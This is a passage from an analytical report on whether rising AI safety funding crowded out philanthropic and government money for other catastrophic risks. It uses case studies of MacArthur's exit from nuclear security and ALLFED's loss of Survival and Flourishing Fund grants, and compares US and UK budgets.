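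A nuclear group that reorients in this way may keep its whole budget and still do less of its old work. Suppose it has ten analysts and wins a grant for a project on AI in early-warning systems. If it hires two people for the project, its other work continues, but if it reassigns two of the ten, a fifth of its old work stops even though its income has risen.

Coefficient Giving's biosecurity programme doesn't seem to follow such a rule. Its four main lines of defence are protective equipment, buildings that are harder for pathogens to spread in, detection systems that work for any pathogen, and fast medical countermeasures (Coefficient Giving). All four would help whether or not AI contributed to the outbreak. Even if half of the programme's $65 million in 2025 and none of its $30 million in 2024 had gone to AI-related projects, funding for other biosecurity work would still have risen from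 $30 million to $32.5 million.

AI grants can also reduce other risks. In 2024 Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team spent roughly $25 million on better tests of what AI agents can do. According to Berger, governments and AI companies already use some of these tests to measure whether AI could help create a pandemic. An analyst would normally count these grants as AI spending, which understates what funders spend on preventing pandemics.

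### Other things that moved the money

The FTX Future Fund, financed by Sam Bankman-Fried's crypto exchange, made grants for work on both AI and pandemics until the exchange collapsed in November 2022. Its closure hurt both AI safety and biosecurity, so the collapse alone can't explain why AI funding recovered faster than funding for other risks. The remaining funders had to choose which of the fund's former projects to support. If they mostly chose AI projects because they had become more worried about AGI, then that worry displaced funding for other risks, even though fraud caused the initial loss.

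Good Ventures' wealth also changed around this time. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024) reports that its annual giving nearly doubled in two years, to over $750 million. According to a summary of the same review, Open Philanthropy went through a 50 per cent fall in assets and a recovery, and also faced the funding gaps left by FTX. So a large foundation's giving doesn't closely follow its wealth from year to year, and it can keep making grants through a bad market.

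Some of the growth in Coefficient Giving's funding in 2025, for biosecurity as well as AI, may have been a recovery from a drop in 2024. If its total for 2025 was only a little over $1 billion, a rise of over 50 per cent means that it gave less than about $700 million in 2024. That is less than it gave in 2023, unless the foundation counted differently.

The United States cut foreign aid in 2025, the same year that Coefficient Giving doubled its AI grants. That March, Berger wrote that turmoil at the US Agency for International Development had halted the work of one of the foundation's large grantees, a programme that tests and expands cheap ways of reducing poverty. A year later he listed the decline in government aid among the reasons the foundation was finding more good opportunities. The cuts make an extra dollar for global health more valuable, which could draw money away from every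 existential risk, including AI.

### Fortunes made from AI

Far more money may be coming. Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimates in *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026) that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year in intended giving. Much of it comes from the OpenAI Foundation, whose 26 per cent stake in OpenAI was worth about $220 billion when she wrote in May, and from Anthropic's seven co-founders, who have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Anthropic has since listed on the stock market at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which makes the founders' pledge worth $112 billion (KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The company will also put 5 per cent of its shares, about $75 billion at that price, into a public benefit fund.

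Ransohoff's estimate is for intended giving, and people often give more slowly than they intend. One contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* points out that after earlier waves of wealth the rich gave away only about 1 to 1.5 per cent a year, while Ransohoff assumes roughly 10 per cent. At those lower rates, her range would fall to between $4 billion and $15 billion a year. The same contributor thinks her estimate could also be much too low. A philanthropy adviser in Spear's' *How the AI mega-IPOs could reshape philanthropy* says he has yet to see "hard evidence" of billions going to big problems.

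Even $4 billion a year would be about four times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI in 2026, but existential risk may get only a small part of it. The OpenAI Foundation plans to divide its first-year $1 billion pledge among life sciences and curing diseases, jobs and the economy, AI resilience, and community programmes. Its $25 billion commitment is for curing diseases and AI resilience. Some of the resilience money might pay for biosecurity, but none of the listed areas appears to cover arms control or emergency food.

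Most of this money hasn't reached charities, so its arrival can't explain the grants made so far. KSL reports that many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until the spring after the listing. But Coefficient Giving says it is already growing, partly to give organisations time to hire and plan before the new money arrives. For that reason it is increasing its grants for biosecurity, global health and farm animal welfare as well as for AI. This is the best sign of crowding in in these records, because the prospect of AI fortunes is bringing forward money for causes that have little to do with AI. The records of SFF and the pooled funds show no such gain for the smaller existential risks.

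Good Ventures may benefit from the same boom. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and a spokesperson said that he and Tuna moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. If that nonprofit funds the same causes, some of the growth in biosecurity grants may come from Anthropic's rising value.

So far, Coefficient Giving has raised its own AI grants in anticipation of the new donors. That is reasonable while the field is too small to use the money those donors will bring. If Coefficient Giving kept raising its AI grants after they arrived, that would be a worse sign for funding for the other risks.

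### Gaps in the records

Coefficient Giving's public database generally leaves out money from donors other than Good Ventures. Berger said those donors provided about 15 per cent of the funds Coefficient Giving raised or directed in 2024, and that the database gave an increasingly inaccurate picture of its work. The gap has probably widened since, because outside donors gave over $200 million in 2025. A count based on the database could include every AI grant from Good Ventures but miss a nuclear or biosecurity grant from another donor.

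Future grant records may be less complete. Anthropic is setting up its public benefit fund as a company it owns, so the fund won't have to file public tax returns or pay out a minimum each year. Anthropic has said it will report on the fund's activities, but Wolfolds told The New Indian Express that this transparency will be voluntary. The Transformative AI Fund will keep some grants out of its public database for privacy, though it plans to include them in its published totals.

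The amount recommended can also differ from the amount paid. SFF often gives applicants an advance, called a speculation grant, before its evaluators finish. In 2025, ALLFED's final recommendation was $30,000, but it had already been promised a $40,000 advance. The Center for AI Safety's final recommendation was $289,000, and it had been promised about $434,000. Most SFF grants are also for general support, which recipients can spend on any of their work, so an analyst has to guess from a website how much of a grant went to each risk.

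Lists of grants also leave out failed applications. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) partly fills this gap by naming groups that the fund's evaluators would have supported if more money had been available. A smaller AI field would probably have meant more money for nuclear and food groups if they ranked just below the last AI grant, but if they ranked far below it, the money would have gone to other causes first.

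SFF could measure this more directly than any outside researcher, because it has its evaluators' curves for every applicant. It could rerun its software for a given round with the same budget but without the AI applicants. This would give an upper estimate of what each other charity lost to them in that round. The true loss would be smaller if Tallinn would have given less without the AI applicants.

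## Nuclear security and food resilience as case studies

The MacArthur Foundation, the largest private funder of nuclear security, decided in 2021 to leave the field, for reasons that had little or nothing to do with AI. The food resilience group ALLFED lost most of its support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) in 2024. That loss probably had something to do with AI, although ALLFED's funding partly recovered in 2026, when AI was attracting more money than ever. In both cases someone involved gave a reason for the loss, and the dates are clear enough to check it.

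### Why MacArthur left

The MacArthur Foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World* puts its nuclear giving since 1984, when its peace and security programme began, at nearly 2,000 grants and roughly $550 million. In the final years of this funding, the money came through Nuclear Challenges, one of the foundation's "Big Bets", which are time-limited programmes with ambitious goals. According to Persbo and Seyle's *Reclaiming Relevance* (2025), the goals of Nuclear Challenges were to end production of weapons-usable nuclear material and eliminate existing stocks by 2025.

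Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, who ran the programme, wrote that after a long review they saw no "line of sight" to those goals in the time available. They date the announcement to February 2021, while other accounts date it to June or July, perhaps because grantees heard before the press did. MacArthur set aside $30 million for final grants, planned to commit all of it by mid-2022, and scheduled the programme to end in December 2023.

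MacArthur may have had reasons it didn't publish, but AI is unlikely to have been one of them. It made the decision well over a year before ChatGPT came out, and the plans for its final grants show no sign of a turn towards AI. They covered new people entering the field, research that questioned nuclear deterrence, the security risks of building more nuclear power to fight climate change, and support for a few key organisations.

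To show displacement, we would need evidence that MacArthur closed Nuclear Challenges because it wanted to fund AI, or that it would otherwise have started a new nuclear programme. Grants to AI work since the closure would not be enough, because a foundation that closes one programme will eventually spend the money on something else, and by late 2023 several large American foundations were funding work on AI.

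MacArthur was also far from the first foundation to leave. Persbo and Seyle cite a former MacArthur vice president who counted 75 foundations making grants in international security in 1984, 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994. The Ford Foundation and the W. Alton Jones Foundation withdrew in the 2000s. Some funders thought arms control had stalled, and many analysts doubted that private money had done much to end the Cold War. International security programmes were also turning to terrorism and civil wars, a kind of displacement that did not involve AI.

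Persbo and Seyle, writing in 2025, do not blame AI for the nuclear field's lack of funding, although it would have been an easy explanation at the time. Both work for PAX sapiens, which funds nuclear work and wants others to do the same.

### How far nuclear funding fell, and when

The steepest fall appears in the recent funding totals listed as background to *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* (2022), a question on the forecasting site Manifold.

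| Year | Philanthropic funding for nuclear issues | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $45.9 million | |
| 2017 | $72.9 million | +$27.0 million |
| 2018 | $83.7 million | +$10.8 million |
| 2019 | $49.8 million | −$33.9 million |
| 2020 | $33.5 million | −$16.3 million |
| 2021 | $27.2 million | −$6.3 million |

By these figures, funding fell by $56.5 million between 2018 and 2021, and almost 90% of that drop came before MacArthur announced its exit. All of it came before public attention to AI surged in 2023. AI safety already had funders in 2018, but the two largest nuclear funders, MacArthur and the Carnegie Corporation of New York, were not among the main ones.

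The yearly totals in the question probably come from the Peace and Security Funding Map. They are given without a source, but the map is the stated source for the answer. The map uses data from the Peace and Security Funders Group, an association of foundations, and Candid, which collects information about nonprofits.

Funding estimates for 2018 alone vary widely. Longview Philanthropy (2022) quotes two estimates of the field's total funding, both apparently for that year, and MacArthur's share of each. Multiplying each total by MacArthur's share shows where the estimates disagree.

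| Count | Whole field | MacArthur | All other funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace and Security Funding Index | $51.9 million | $28 million | $24 million |
| ORS Impact, a consultancy | $81 million | $36 million | $45 million |

MacArthur's own grants account for about $8 million of the $29 million gap. The rest comes from other funders, so ORS Impact probably counted funders or grants that the index left out. Longview doesn't explain the difference, but analysts could disagree about whether a general grant to a peace group counts as nuclear funding, or whether to count a three-year grant all at once. Some nuclear groups also pass money on to others, so a careless count can include the same dollar twice.

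The gap between $51.9 million and Manifold's $83.7 million is stranger, because both figures seem to come from the same association's data. One possible reason is that foundations often report their grants a year or more late, so a count made soon after 2018 would have missed some of that year's grants.

If so, Manifold's figure for 2021 was probably also too low, since it dates from 2022. If it captured only about 62 per cent of the true total, as the lower count for 2018 appears to have done, funding in 2021 would have been about $44 million, and the fall since 2018 would be a little under half instead of two-thirds. The drop in 2019 is harder to explain this way, because funders had had more time to report those grants.

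The year 2018 is also a misleading place to start. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) reports that MacArthur averaged about $15 million a year in nuclear grants between 2014 and 2020, but on either count it gave around twice that in 2018. It may have renewed several multi-year grants at once, in which case some decline in 2019 was inevitable even if its interest in nuclear weapons hadn't changed. Measured from 2016 instead, the fall to 2021 is $18.7 million, or 41 per cent.

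The same unevenness explains why some people say MacArthur provided half of the field's money and others say a third. Its share was about half in 2018. Toma estimates that the field's total funding is usually about $47 million a year, and MacArthur's $15 million is roughly a third of that.

### Whether AI kept new nuclear funders away

Attention to AI risk could still have reduced nuclear security funding later, by attracting donors who would otherwise have replaced MacArthur. Toma expected most of the money to be replaced. MacArthur's final grants were about $10 million a year, and Longview planned to give about the same, so total funding would hardly change until the end of 2023. After that, Toma expected the field to be about $5 million a year short.

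Longview, which also funds AI safety, entered nuclear security because MacArthur was leaving. It launched a nuclear programme in December 2021 and hired Carl Robichaud, who had run Carnegie's nuclear programme, the second largest in the field. Its first grant was $1.6 million to the Council on Strategic Risks, mainly for work on policies that make a conflict less likely to escalate to nuclear war. Longview's entry is evidence against the view that interest in AI makes funders indifferent to nuclear war.

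In December 2022 Longview Philanthropy noted on its announcement that the budget was now "to be determined" while it looked for new funders. Without Longview's $10 million, the annual shortfall that Toma predicted would have been $15 million.

Longview doesn't explain in its note what had happened. One plausible cause is the collapse of FTX the month before, which left many groups looking for money. AI is a much less plausible cause, because ChatGPT was only a few weeks old and the surge of publicity about extinction risk from AI was still months away.

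The later trend is harder to judge. Todd guessed in 2024 that nuclear security was receiving about $30 million a year from philanthropy. Manifold's figure for 2021 was $27.2 million, so funding may have stayed roughly level while AI safety boomed. But Todd's number is a guess, and Manifold's may be too low. If the true total for 2021 was closer to $44 million, the field lost another $14 million by 2024, about as much as MacArthur used to give.

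New money began to arrive in 2025, when Carnegie, Longview, Founders Pledge, PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor set up the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, with $10.2 million to give away over two years. Groups apply once, and each funder decides for itself which projects to support. Persbo and Seyle hope this arrangement will attract donors by making it easier for them to compare proposals and match one another's grants.

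Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) reports that nearly 500 projects applied and twelve received a total of $5.44 million. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* had reported that the grants would probably be at least $500,000 each, but nine of the twelve were smaller.

Longview supported ten of the twelve projects, more than any other named member. Carnegie supported eight, PAX sapiens five and Founders Pledge one. The announcement doesn't include how much each funder gave, so Longview may not have given the most. Still, Longview, which funds a lot of AI safety work, has become one of the most active nuclear funders.

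The consortium's $5.1 million a year is about a third of what MacArthur used to give. Some of that money may not be new, because Carnegie and Longview were already funding nuclear work and might have spent it without a consortium. Sweden's Global Challenges Foundation joined in January 2026, and the consortium invited a second set of proposals in May.

The first round attracted more than $68 million in promising proposals, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, so the funders left over $62 million of them unfunded. The real shortage is probably smaller, because Longview is trying to raise money and applicants often ask several funders to support the same project. But the figure makes it hard to argue that nuclear funding is low because nobody has good ideas.

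Coefficient Giving increased its AI safety grants by $183 million in 2025, about three times that $62 million. It might not have spent any of the increase on nuclear work otherwise, so the comparison doesn't show that AI safety displaced nuclear funding. But if even 8 cents of each dollar would otherwise have gone to nuclear security, the field would have received another $15 million, enough to replace MacArthur's funding completely. Displacement that small would be almost impossible to detect in the totals.

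AI may also have changed what nuclear funders pay for. Longview pays particular attention to the effects of AI on nuclear weapons, and the consortium's launch emphasised AI and space. Yet none of the twelve winning projects has AI in its title, and only one mentions emerging technologies. Three projects, which received $1.36 million in total, are about space. The others deal with familiar subjects such as crisis communication, deterrence and the size of China's arsenal. Some may still involve AI, but nuclear groups evidently don't have to present their work as AI projects to win this money.

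The best test of whether AI kept donors away from nuclear work would be to ask the people Longview approached after December 2022. If several of them said they had considered nuclear work and chosen AI safety instead, that would be good evidence of displacement. If they gave to global health, or gave nothing, AI would not be the explanation.

Even if other donors had fully replaced MacArthur's funding, the money might have come too late for some groups. Toma noted that MacArthur had supported several organisations with few other major funders, and predicted a "potentially irreversible" brain drain. Chang and colleagues describe two grantees that did not wait for a new donor. One used a MacArthur award to win matching funds from an individual, and the other wanted to turn its last grant into an endowment for a permanent nuclear policy fellowship.

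### How ALLFED lost its main funder

ALLFED's funding history is easier to follow because most of its money came from one source. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists these recommended grants.

| Round | Grants to ALLFED |
|---|---|
| 2019, fourth quarter | $10,000 |
| 2021, first half | $175,000 |
| 2021, second half | $979,000 |
| 2022, second half | $427,000 |
| 2023, first half | $1,159,000 |
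| 2024 | $113,000 |
| 2025 | $30,000 |
| 2026 | $581,000, plus $92,000 if ALLFED raises outside money |

ALLFED received an average of about $913,000 a year from 2021 to 2023, and about $72,000 a year in 2024 and 2025. The drop of roughly $840,000 a year is close to the $800,000 that it tried to raise in its emergency appeal, and is enough by itself to explain the 2024 crisis.

ALLFED had also received funding from the FTX Future Fund, and FTX's collapse made it more dependent on SFF. ALLFED (2022) reported that the collapse had worsened its finances and credited the $1,154,000 it had received through SFF in 2021 with helping it survive. The large grant in 2023 then postponed the problem for another year.

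Denkenberger wrote that ALLFED learned at the end of 2024 that it would receive far less than expected. Without new money, it would have to make large cuts to its team in June 2025. By November, it had halved both its team and its programmes. It was then seeking about $400,000 beyond what it expected from major funders to keep its core staff and most important projects going for a year.

Some effects of the cuts will take time to appear. ALLFED submitted 16 academic papers in 2024 and released 16 in 2025, the year of the cuts, so its published research didn't fall. But papers often take a year or more to write and publish, and many of those released in 2025 must have been under way before anyone left. The cuts affected practical work sooner. ALLFED put several food-security projects on hold, and in November 2025 it was still seeking $100,000 to grow crops in a chamber that reproduces nuclear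 winter conditions.

### How far to trust ALLFED's explanation

Denkenberger blamed the fund's move towards AI safety. He had reason to prefer that explanation because he was asking readers for money, and an appeal is stronger if the funder changed its priorities than if it decided ALLFED's work was less useful than it had thought. He may also not know why the evaluators scored ALLFED as they did, since the fund's list of grants doesn't include reasons.

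On the other hand, he had reasons to be careful. He published the claim on a forum popular with people who work on existential risk, where anyone involved in the fund's decision could have corrected him. ALLFED also needed the fund's goodwill, since it would be applying again. And he agreed that AI safety should receive more money in total than resilience work, arguing only that the next dollar would do about as much good in either field.

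The fund's other grants partly support his view. In 2024 it recommended $424,000 for Global Shield, which campaigns for better government policy on all catastrophic risks, and $53,000 for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small research group it had supported on and off since 2019. Neither group appears on the fund's grant lists for 2025 or 2026. They may not have applied, but we would expect this pattern if the fund were moving away from general work on catastrophes.

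The fund still gave Global Shield $424,000 in 2024, so a general move towards AI doesn't fully explain why ALLFED received only $113,000 in that round. The fund may also have had reservations about ALLFED itself.

The evaluators may have doubted ALLFED's estimates of how much good its work does, as other people had for years. ALLFED quotes an outside evaluator, Nuño Sempere, who disagreed strongly with its figures but thought there was a fairly solid case for having an organisation in this area. In 2022 it also described a grant investigator's concern that it had misjudged a key number in its own favour. ALLFED worked with the investigator to revise the model, and says the conclusions barely changed.

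Coefficient Giving had never funded ALLFED. After the emergency appeal, several Coefficient Giving teams discussed the request and decided it didn't fit their programmes. ALLFED says it never received a direct reason. Its projects fall between the usual categories of AI, biosecurity and climate, so a foundation organised around those categories could turn it down without anyone there having a low opinion of its work.

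These doubts can explain why ALLFED had so few other funders, but they explain the timing of the cut less well. Sempere's criticism and the investigator's concern both came before the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1,159,000 in 2023, the most it has ever given ALLFED. For doubts to explain a 90 per cent cut a year later, either the evaluators must have learned something new or the Fund must have used different evaluators.

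The fund's evaluators change regularly, so they may well have been different people. ALLFED's grants had always been erratic, rising from $175,000 to $979,000 within 2021, then dropping to $427,000 in 2022 before recovering. One bad year could therefore result from an unsympathetic panel, but it is harder to explain by chance two in a row that were both far below the total for any year from 2021 to 2023.

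ALLFED's own progress could also have played a part. It says it has worked out the technology to feed everyone in even some of the most extreme scenarios, and that the remaining work is largely on policy and economics. An evaluator who accepted that claim could conclude that governments should take over, or that the most valuable research was finished.

The fund could settle much of this by comparing the curves its evaluators entered in 2023 and 2024 for the value of grants to ALLFED. If ALLFED's curves stayed about the same while those for AI groups rose, AI displaced its funding. If ALLFED's curves fell, the evaluators had come to think less of its work, and it might have lost the money even without any AI applicants. If both happened, the curves would show how much each contributed.

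### The partial recovery in 2026

In 2026 Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder of SFF's main round. If the fund lists the amounts in the same order as the donors, ALLFED received $562,000 from Moskovitz and $19,000 from Tallinn, who offered another $92,000 in matching money if it raised funds elsewhere. Excluding the matching money, the total is about half of what ALLFED received in 2023.

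SFF distributed far more money than usual that year, again mostly to AI groups, and ALLFED still received 19 times as much as in 2025. This is evidence against the idea that AI funding steadily pushes everything else out. The evaluators also supported a large grant as soon as another donor's money was available, which makes it less likely that funders had lost confidence in ALLFED's work.

Tallinn's share of ALLFED's grant may have been only $19,000 because Moskovitz's money covered the rest, not because Tallinn was still uninterested in food resilience. The fund's biosecurity grants suggest this explanation. In 2025, when Tallinn was the only donor, the fund recommended $2.25 million of his money for SecureBio and SecureDNA. In 2026 the two groups received only $61,000 from Tallinn but $1.56 million from Moskovitz. It's more likely that Moskovitz's money covered these grants and left Tallinn's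 free for other projects, as theory predicts for funders who care only about total funding, than that Tallinn gave up on biosecurity within a year.

ALLFED is still in a weak position. It again depends on one round of one fund for much of its income, and most of that money comes from a donor who hadn't supported it through his own foundation. It also has to rebuild a team that it cut by half, and staff who left in 2025 may not come back.

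### Comparing the two losses

| | Nuclear security | ALLFED |
|---|---|---|
| Main funder that withdrew | MacArthur | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| When funding fell | Mostly 2019 to 2021 | 2024 |
| Funder's stated reason | It couldn't reach its goals in time | None published |
| Main funder of AI safety at the time? | No | Yes |
| Later support | At least $5.4 million from the consortium | $581,000 in 2026, plus a matching offer |

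The nuclear case is a reason not to blame AI for every funding loss that follows the AI boom. A field with a few large donors can lose much of its funding because one of them misses a target or wants to try something else. If MacArthur had made the same decision two years later, in early 2023, the timing would have fitted an explanation based on AI, but that explanation would still have been wrong.

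The case that ALLFED lost funding to AI rests on more than timing. Its main funder also gave most of its money to AI, so more money for AI groups could directly mean less for food resilience. Other grantees that worked on catastrophes in general disappeared from the fund's lists soon afterwards. Nuclear groups that relied on MacArthur and Carnegie had no such direct competition with AI safety, and their funding may have stayed roughly level between 2021 and 2024. That difference would be expected if AI displaced money mainly within funds that supported both AI and other risks. However, this compares a single charity with a whole field, and the data on total nuclear funding are poor.

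If AI did cause ALLFED to lose most of Tallinn's support, it may also have provided some of the money that replaced it. Moskovitz's fortune has probably grown with the AI boom, which may be why he had more to give in 2026. But he was already rich enough before the boom to fund ALLFED many times over, and his own foundation had never done so.

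## Government budgets for AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and other hazards

Governments usually fund work on each risk through a different agency. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Department of Commerce tests advanced AI models. The health department buys vaccines for emergencies, the Department of Energy secures nuclear material, and NASA looks for dangerous asteroids. Most of these agencies don't compete with each other for one budget, unlike a foundation's AI and nuclear programmes, which often do.

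### How public money moves

Each year the appropriations committees of the House and the Senate divide a total among twelve subcommittees, and each subcommittee shares its part among the agencies it covers. If a subcommittee gives more to one agency, it has less for its others, but the other eleven subcommittees lose nothing. CAISI and NASA come under the same subcommittee, while energy and health come under two different ones. Congress sometimes passes several of these bills together. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists NASA's 2026 money under a law that also funds the Department of Energy, but each subcommittee still writes its part of such a law under its own ceiling. (American budget years start in October, so 2026 here means October 2025 to September 2026.)

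In Britain the Treasury sets each department's spending limit, usually for several years at a time. The AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so it competes for money most directly with other science and technology programmes.

In both countries officials usually start from last year's figure and change it a little. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) runs much of America's pandemic preparation. ASPR (2026) lists increases of 2 to 3.5 per cent in 2026 for its three largest programmes, which develop, buy and stockpile new drugs and vaccines. Political scientists use the term "punctuated equilibrium" for long periods of small changes interrupted by an occasional big one. The big changes tend to follow a shock such as a war or pandemic, or a change of government.

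Even a determined president can struggle to make large budget changes. For 2026 the White House proposed cutting NASA's planetary science budget to $1.89 billion, but Congress provided $2.54 billion, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. A proposed cut is therefore weak evidence that a programme will lose money.

Large increases often come from outside the annual ceilings, so the money doesn't have to come out of a department's other programmes. Congress paid for most of its response to COVID-19 through emergency laws, and a 2025 law gave NASA another $10 billion, mainly for human spaceflight. The British Treasury can also add money during the year. DSIT received an extra £40.5 million for AI projects in 2025–26. It also records £141 million of new capital funding for the satellite company Eutelsat.

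### Where displacement is possible

An agency with a fixed budget can increase spending on AI only by cutting other work, which may be unrelated to existential risk.

CAISI shows how much the organisation of government matters. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose scientists develop measurement standards for industry. NIST asks for another $16 million for CAISI in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. The table shows how much each of four other budgets would lose if it alone paid for the increase.

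| Budget | 2026 funding | Shares with CAISI | Loss if it paid the $16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST biotechnology | $57 million | An agency account | 28% |
| NASA's asteroid telescope, NEO Surveyor | $300 million | A subcommittee | 5% |
| Nuclear non-proliferation | $2,367 million | Neither | 0.7% |
| ASPR's three largest programmes | $2,900 million | Neither | 0.6% |

Funding CAISI could substantially cut the budget of another, small programme at NIST. But CAISI's budget is far too small to explain a large loss in nuclear or pandemic spending, even if Congress could easily move money between these areas.

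Governments also spend much more on using and promoting AI than on making it safe. The White House Office of Management and Budget describes a $1.2 billion commitment to AI across the Department of Energy to improve energy systems and the department's other work. Even if this AI spending took money from nuclear security, concern about AGI risk would not have caused the cut.

### What the two governments spend

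The table lists the main US budgets in millions of dollars. The last column shows the White House's 2027 request, except for NEO Surveyor, where it shows the amount in a congressional committee's bill.

| Budget | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | no figure | 11 | 27 |
| All AI work at NIST, including CAISI | 51 | 56 | 73 |
| New drugs, vaccines and tests (BARDA) | 1,015 | 1,050 | 654 |
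| Buying them for emergencies (Project BioShield) | 825 | 850 | 725 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 980 | 1,000 | 938 |
| Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense | 10 | 10 | 327 |
| Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation | 2,396 | 2,367 | 2,390 |
| NEO Surveyor | no figure | 300 | 284 |

*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), from members of Congress who want more money for NIST, puts CAISI's current funding at $10 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the 2027 request at $28 million. These figures vary slightly between documents.

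The pandemic figures come from ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request*, which labels them "not comparably adjusted", meaning that a programme's budget can fall simply because officials moved some of its work to another line. BARDA would lose $396 million, but the small Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense line would gain $317 million. If that gain pays for work that BARDA used to do, the real cut is closer to $79 million. The request also creates a $290 million line for management and operations, which may pay for staff that the programmes used to fund.

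The Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation* puts non-proliferation funding at $2,490 million for 2023 and $2,581 million for 2024. By 2026, funding had fallen $214 million from its 2024 level, mostly because of cuts to a programme that removes and disposes of material usable in weapons. CAISI's entire budget equals about 5 per cent of that reduction.

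Planetary defence has done well by comparison. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) shows a request of $304 million for it, slightly more than before, in a budget that would have cut planetary science by almost a third. Congress then gave the NEO Surveyor telescope $34 million more than the White House requested. For 2027, the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026) reports that the committee's $284 million would keep the telescope's launch on schedule.

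NASA projects that its planetary defence funding will fall from $346 million in 2027 to $81 million in 2028, because the NEO Surveyor telescope will need much less money once it is built. If funding falls as planned, someone who compares the fall with the growth of AI spending could easily conclude, wrongly, that AI took money away from planetary defence.

The British government gave the body that became the AI Security Institute an initial £100 million in 2023. DSIT has budgeted £66 million for the institute in 2025–26 and £60 million a year after that until 2029–30. The £60 million is several times CAISI's current budget, but inflation will reduce its value each year, so the institute is unlikely to take a growing amount of money from other programmes. Under the same plan, the budget of DSIT's Office for Life Sciences rises from £129 million to £264 million in 2026–27.

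The institute receives only 12 per cent of the £2 billion that the department set aside for its AI plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Most of the rest is for adopting and developing AI, including much more computing power for researchers.

Britain's 2023 Biological Security Strategy put government spending on biological security at about £1.5 billion a year. Even if the AI Security Institute's whole budget had been taken from that money, it would have cut biological security spending by only about 4 per cent. Several departments share Britain's non-proliferation work, so there is no single budget to compare with the American one. Britain also has no asteroid telescope like NEO Surveyor.

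### The reasons for the cuts

The table lists the main cuts that the White House proposed for 2027 in these fields and the reasons that officials gave.

| Proposed cut | Size | Stated reason | Is AI part of the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing nuclear and radioactive material | $135 million | Extra money from 2026 is still available | No |
| Plutonium disposal | $68 million | Some work moves to weapons production, and an executive order halts most of the rest | No |
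| Hospital Preparedness Program | $240 million | Funding goes to "other activities" | Not named |
| NIST biotechnology | $20 million | Lower costs, and room for "critical and emerging technologies" | Indirectly |
| NASA as a whole | 23% | Ending "unnecessary and overpriced activities" | No |

The official reason for the largest nuclear cut is only partly convincing. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation* says that Congress gave the programme more than the department had requested for 2026, and that the programme can spend the extra in 2027. If that were the whole reason, the budget should recover in 2028. But the department projects $398 million for that year, down from $492 million in 2025, and only $423 million by 2031. The projections grow by almost exactly 2 per cent a year, so officials may have applied a standard formula rather than planned for each year's needs.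 The department also wants foreign partners to pay more of the cost.

Nuclear weapons are a more plausible rival for this money than AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026), the agency requested a 35 per cent increase ($7.1 billion) for its weapons programmes and a 10 per cent cut to its core non-proliferation programmes. The link is explicit for plutonium, where the Department of Energy would transfer a facility for processing old warhead cores from the disposal programme to the programme that makes new cores.

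ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request Highlights* proposes ending the Hospital Preparedness Program, which helps hospitals prepare for emergencies, and the Medical Reserve Corps, which has more than 260,000 volunteers. AABB's *President Trump Proposes Cuts to HHS Funding in 2027 Budget* (2026) reports that the White House wants the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to take over activities related to the hospital program, so some of that work may continue.

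The White House paired its proposed cut to NASA with $731 million more for landing astronauts on the Moon, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Trump FY2027 NASA Budget Supports Moon Missions, But Cuts Everything Else*. The same subcommittee covers NASA and CAISI, and the Moon programme's increase would be about 45 times as large as CAISI's.

The cut to biotechnology at NIST is the best candidate for a case of AI displacing other funding. AI is the only programme that NIST wants to expand, and NIST says it is cutting biotechnology partly to invest in priorities among "critical and emerging technologies". That group includes AI, but it also includes biotechnology and quantum technology, and NIST uses the same wording to justify a $30 million cut to quantum research.

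The cuts are also too large for AI to be the main cause. NIST would cut $145 million from nine research programmes and give $16 million, or 11 per cent of that amount, to AI. If each programme contributed to the AI increase in proportion to its cut, biotechnology would lose $2.3 million to AI and $18.1 million to the general reduction in NIST's budget. Much of this biotechnology work is on measurements for making drugs and chemicals, so only part of the $2.3 million would be a loss to biosecurity.

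Press accounts can make the link to AI seem stronger. Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026) describes the plan as shifting funds from cybersecurity and standards while boosting AI. That fairly describes which budgets would rise and fall, but it doesn't show that the White House made the cuts to pay for AI. The Office of Management and Budget attributes a $2.7 billion cut to the Department of Energy's programmes outside nuclear security to ending green energy programmes, although the department is also spending heavily on AI.

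### Time in Congress

Legislators also have limited time. A committee can hold only so many hearings, and party leaders can bring only so many bills to a vote. If AI took up enough of this time, legislators might pass fewer laws on other risks and do less to oversee work on them, even if funding for that work stayed the same.

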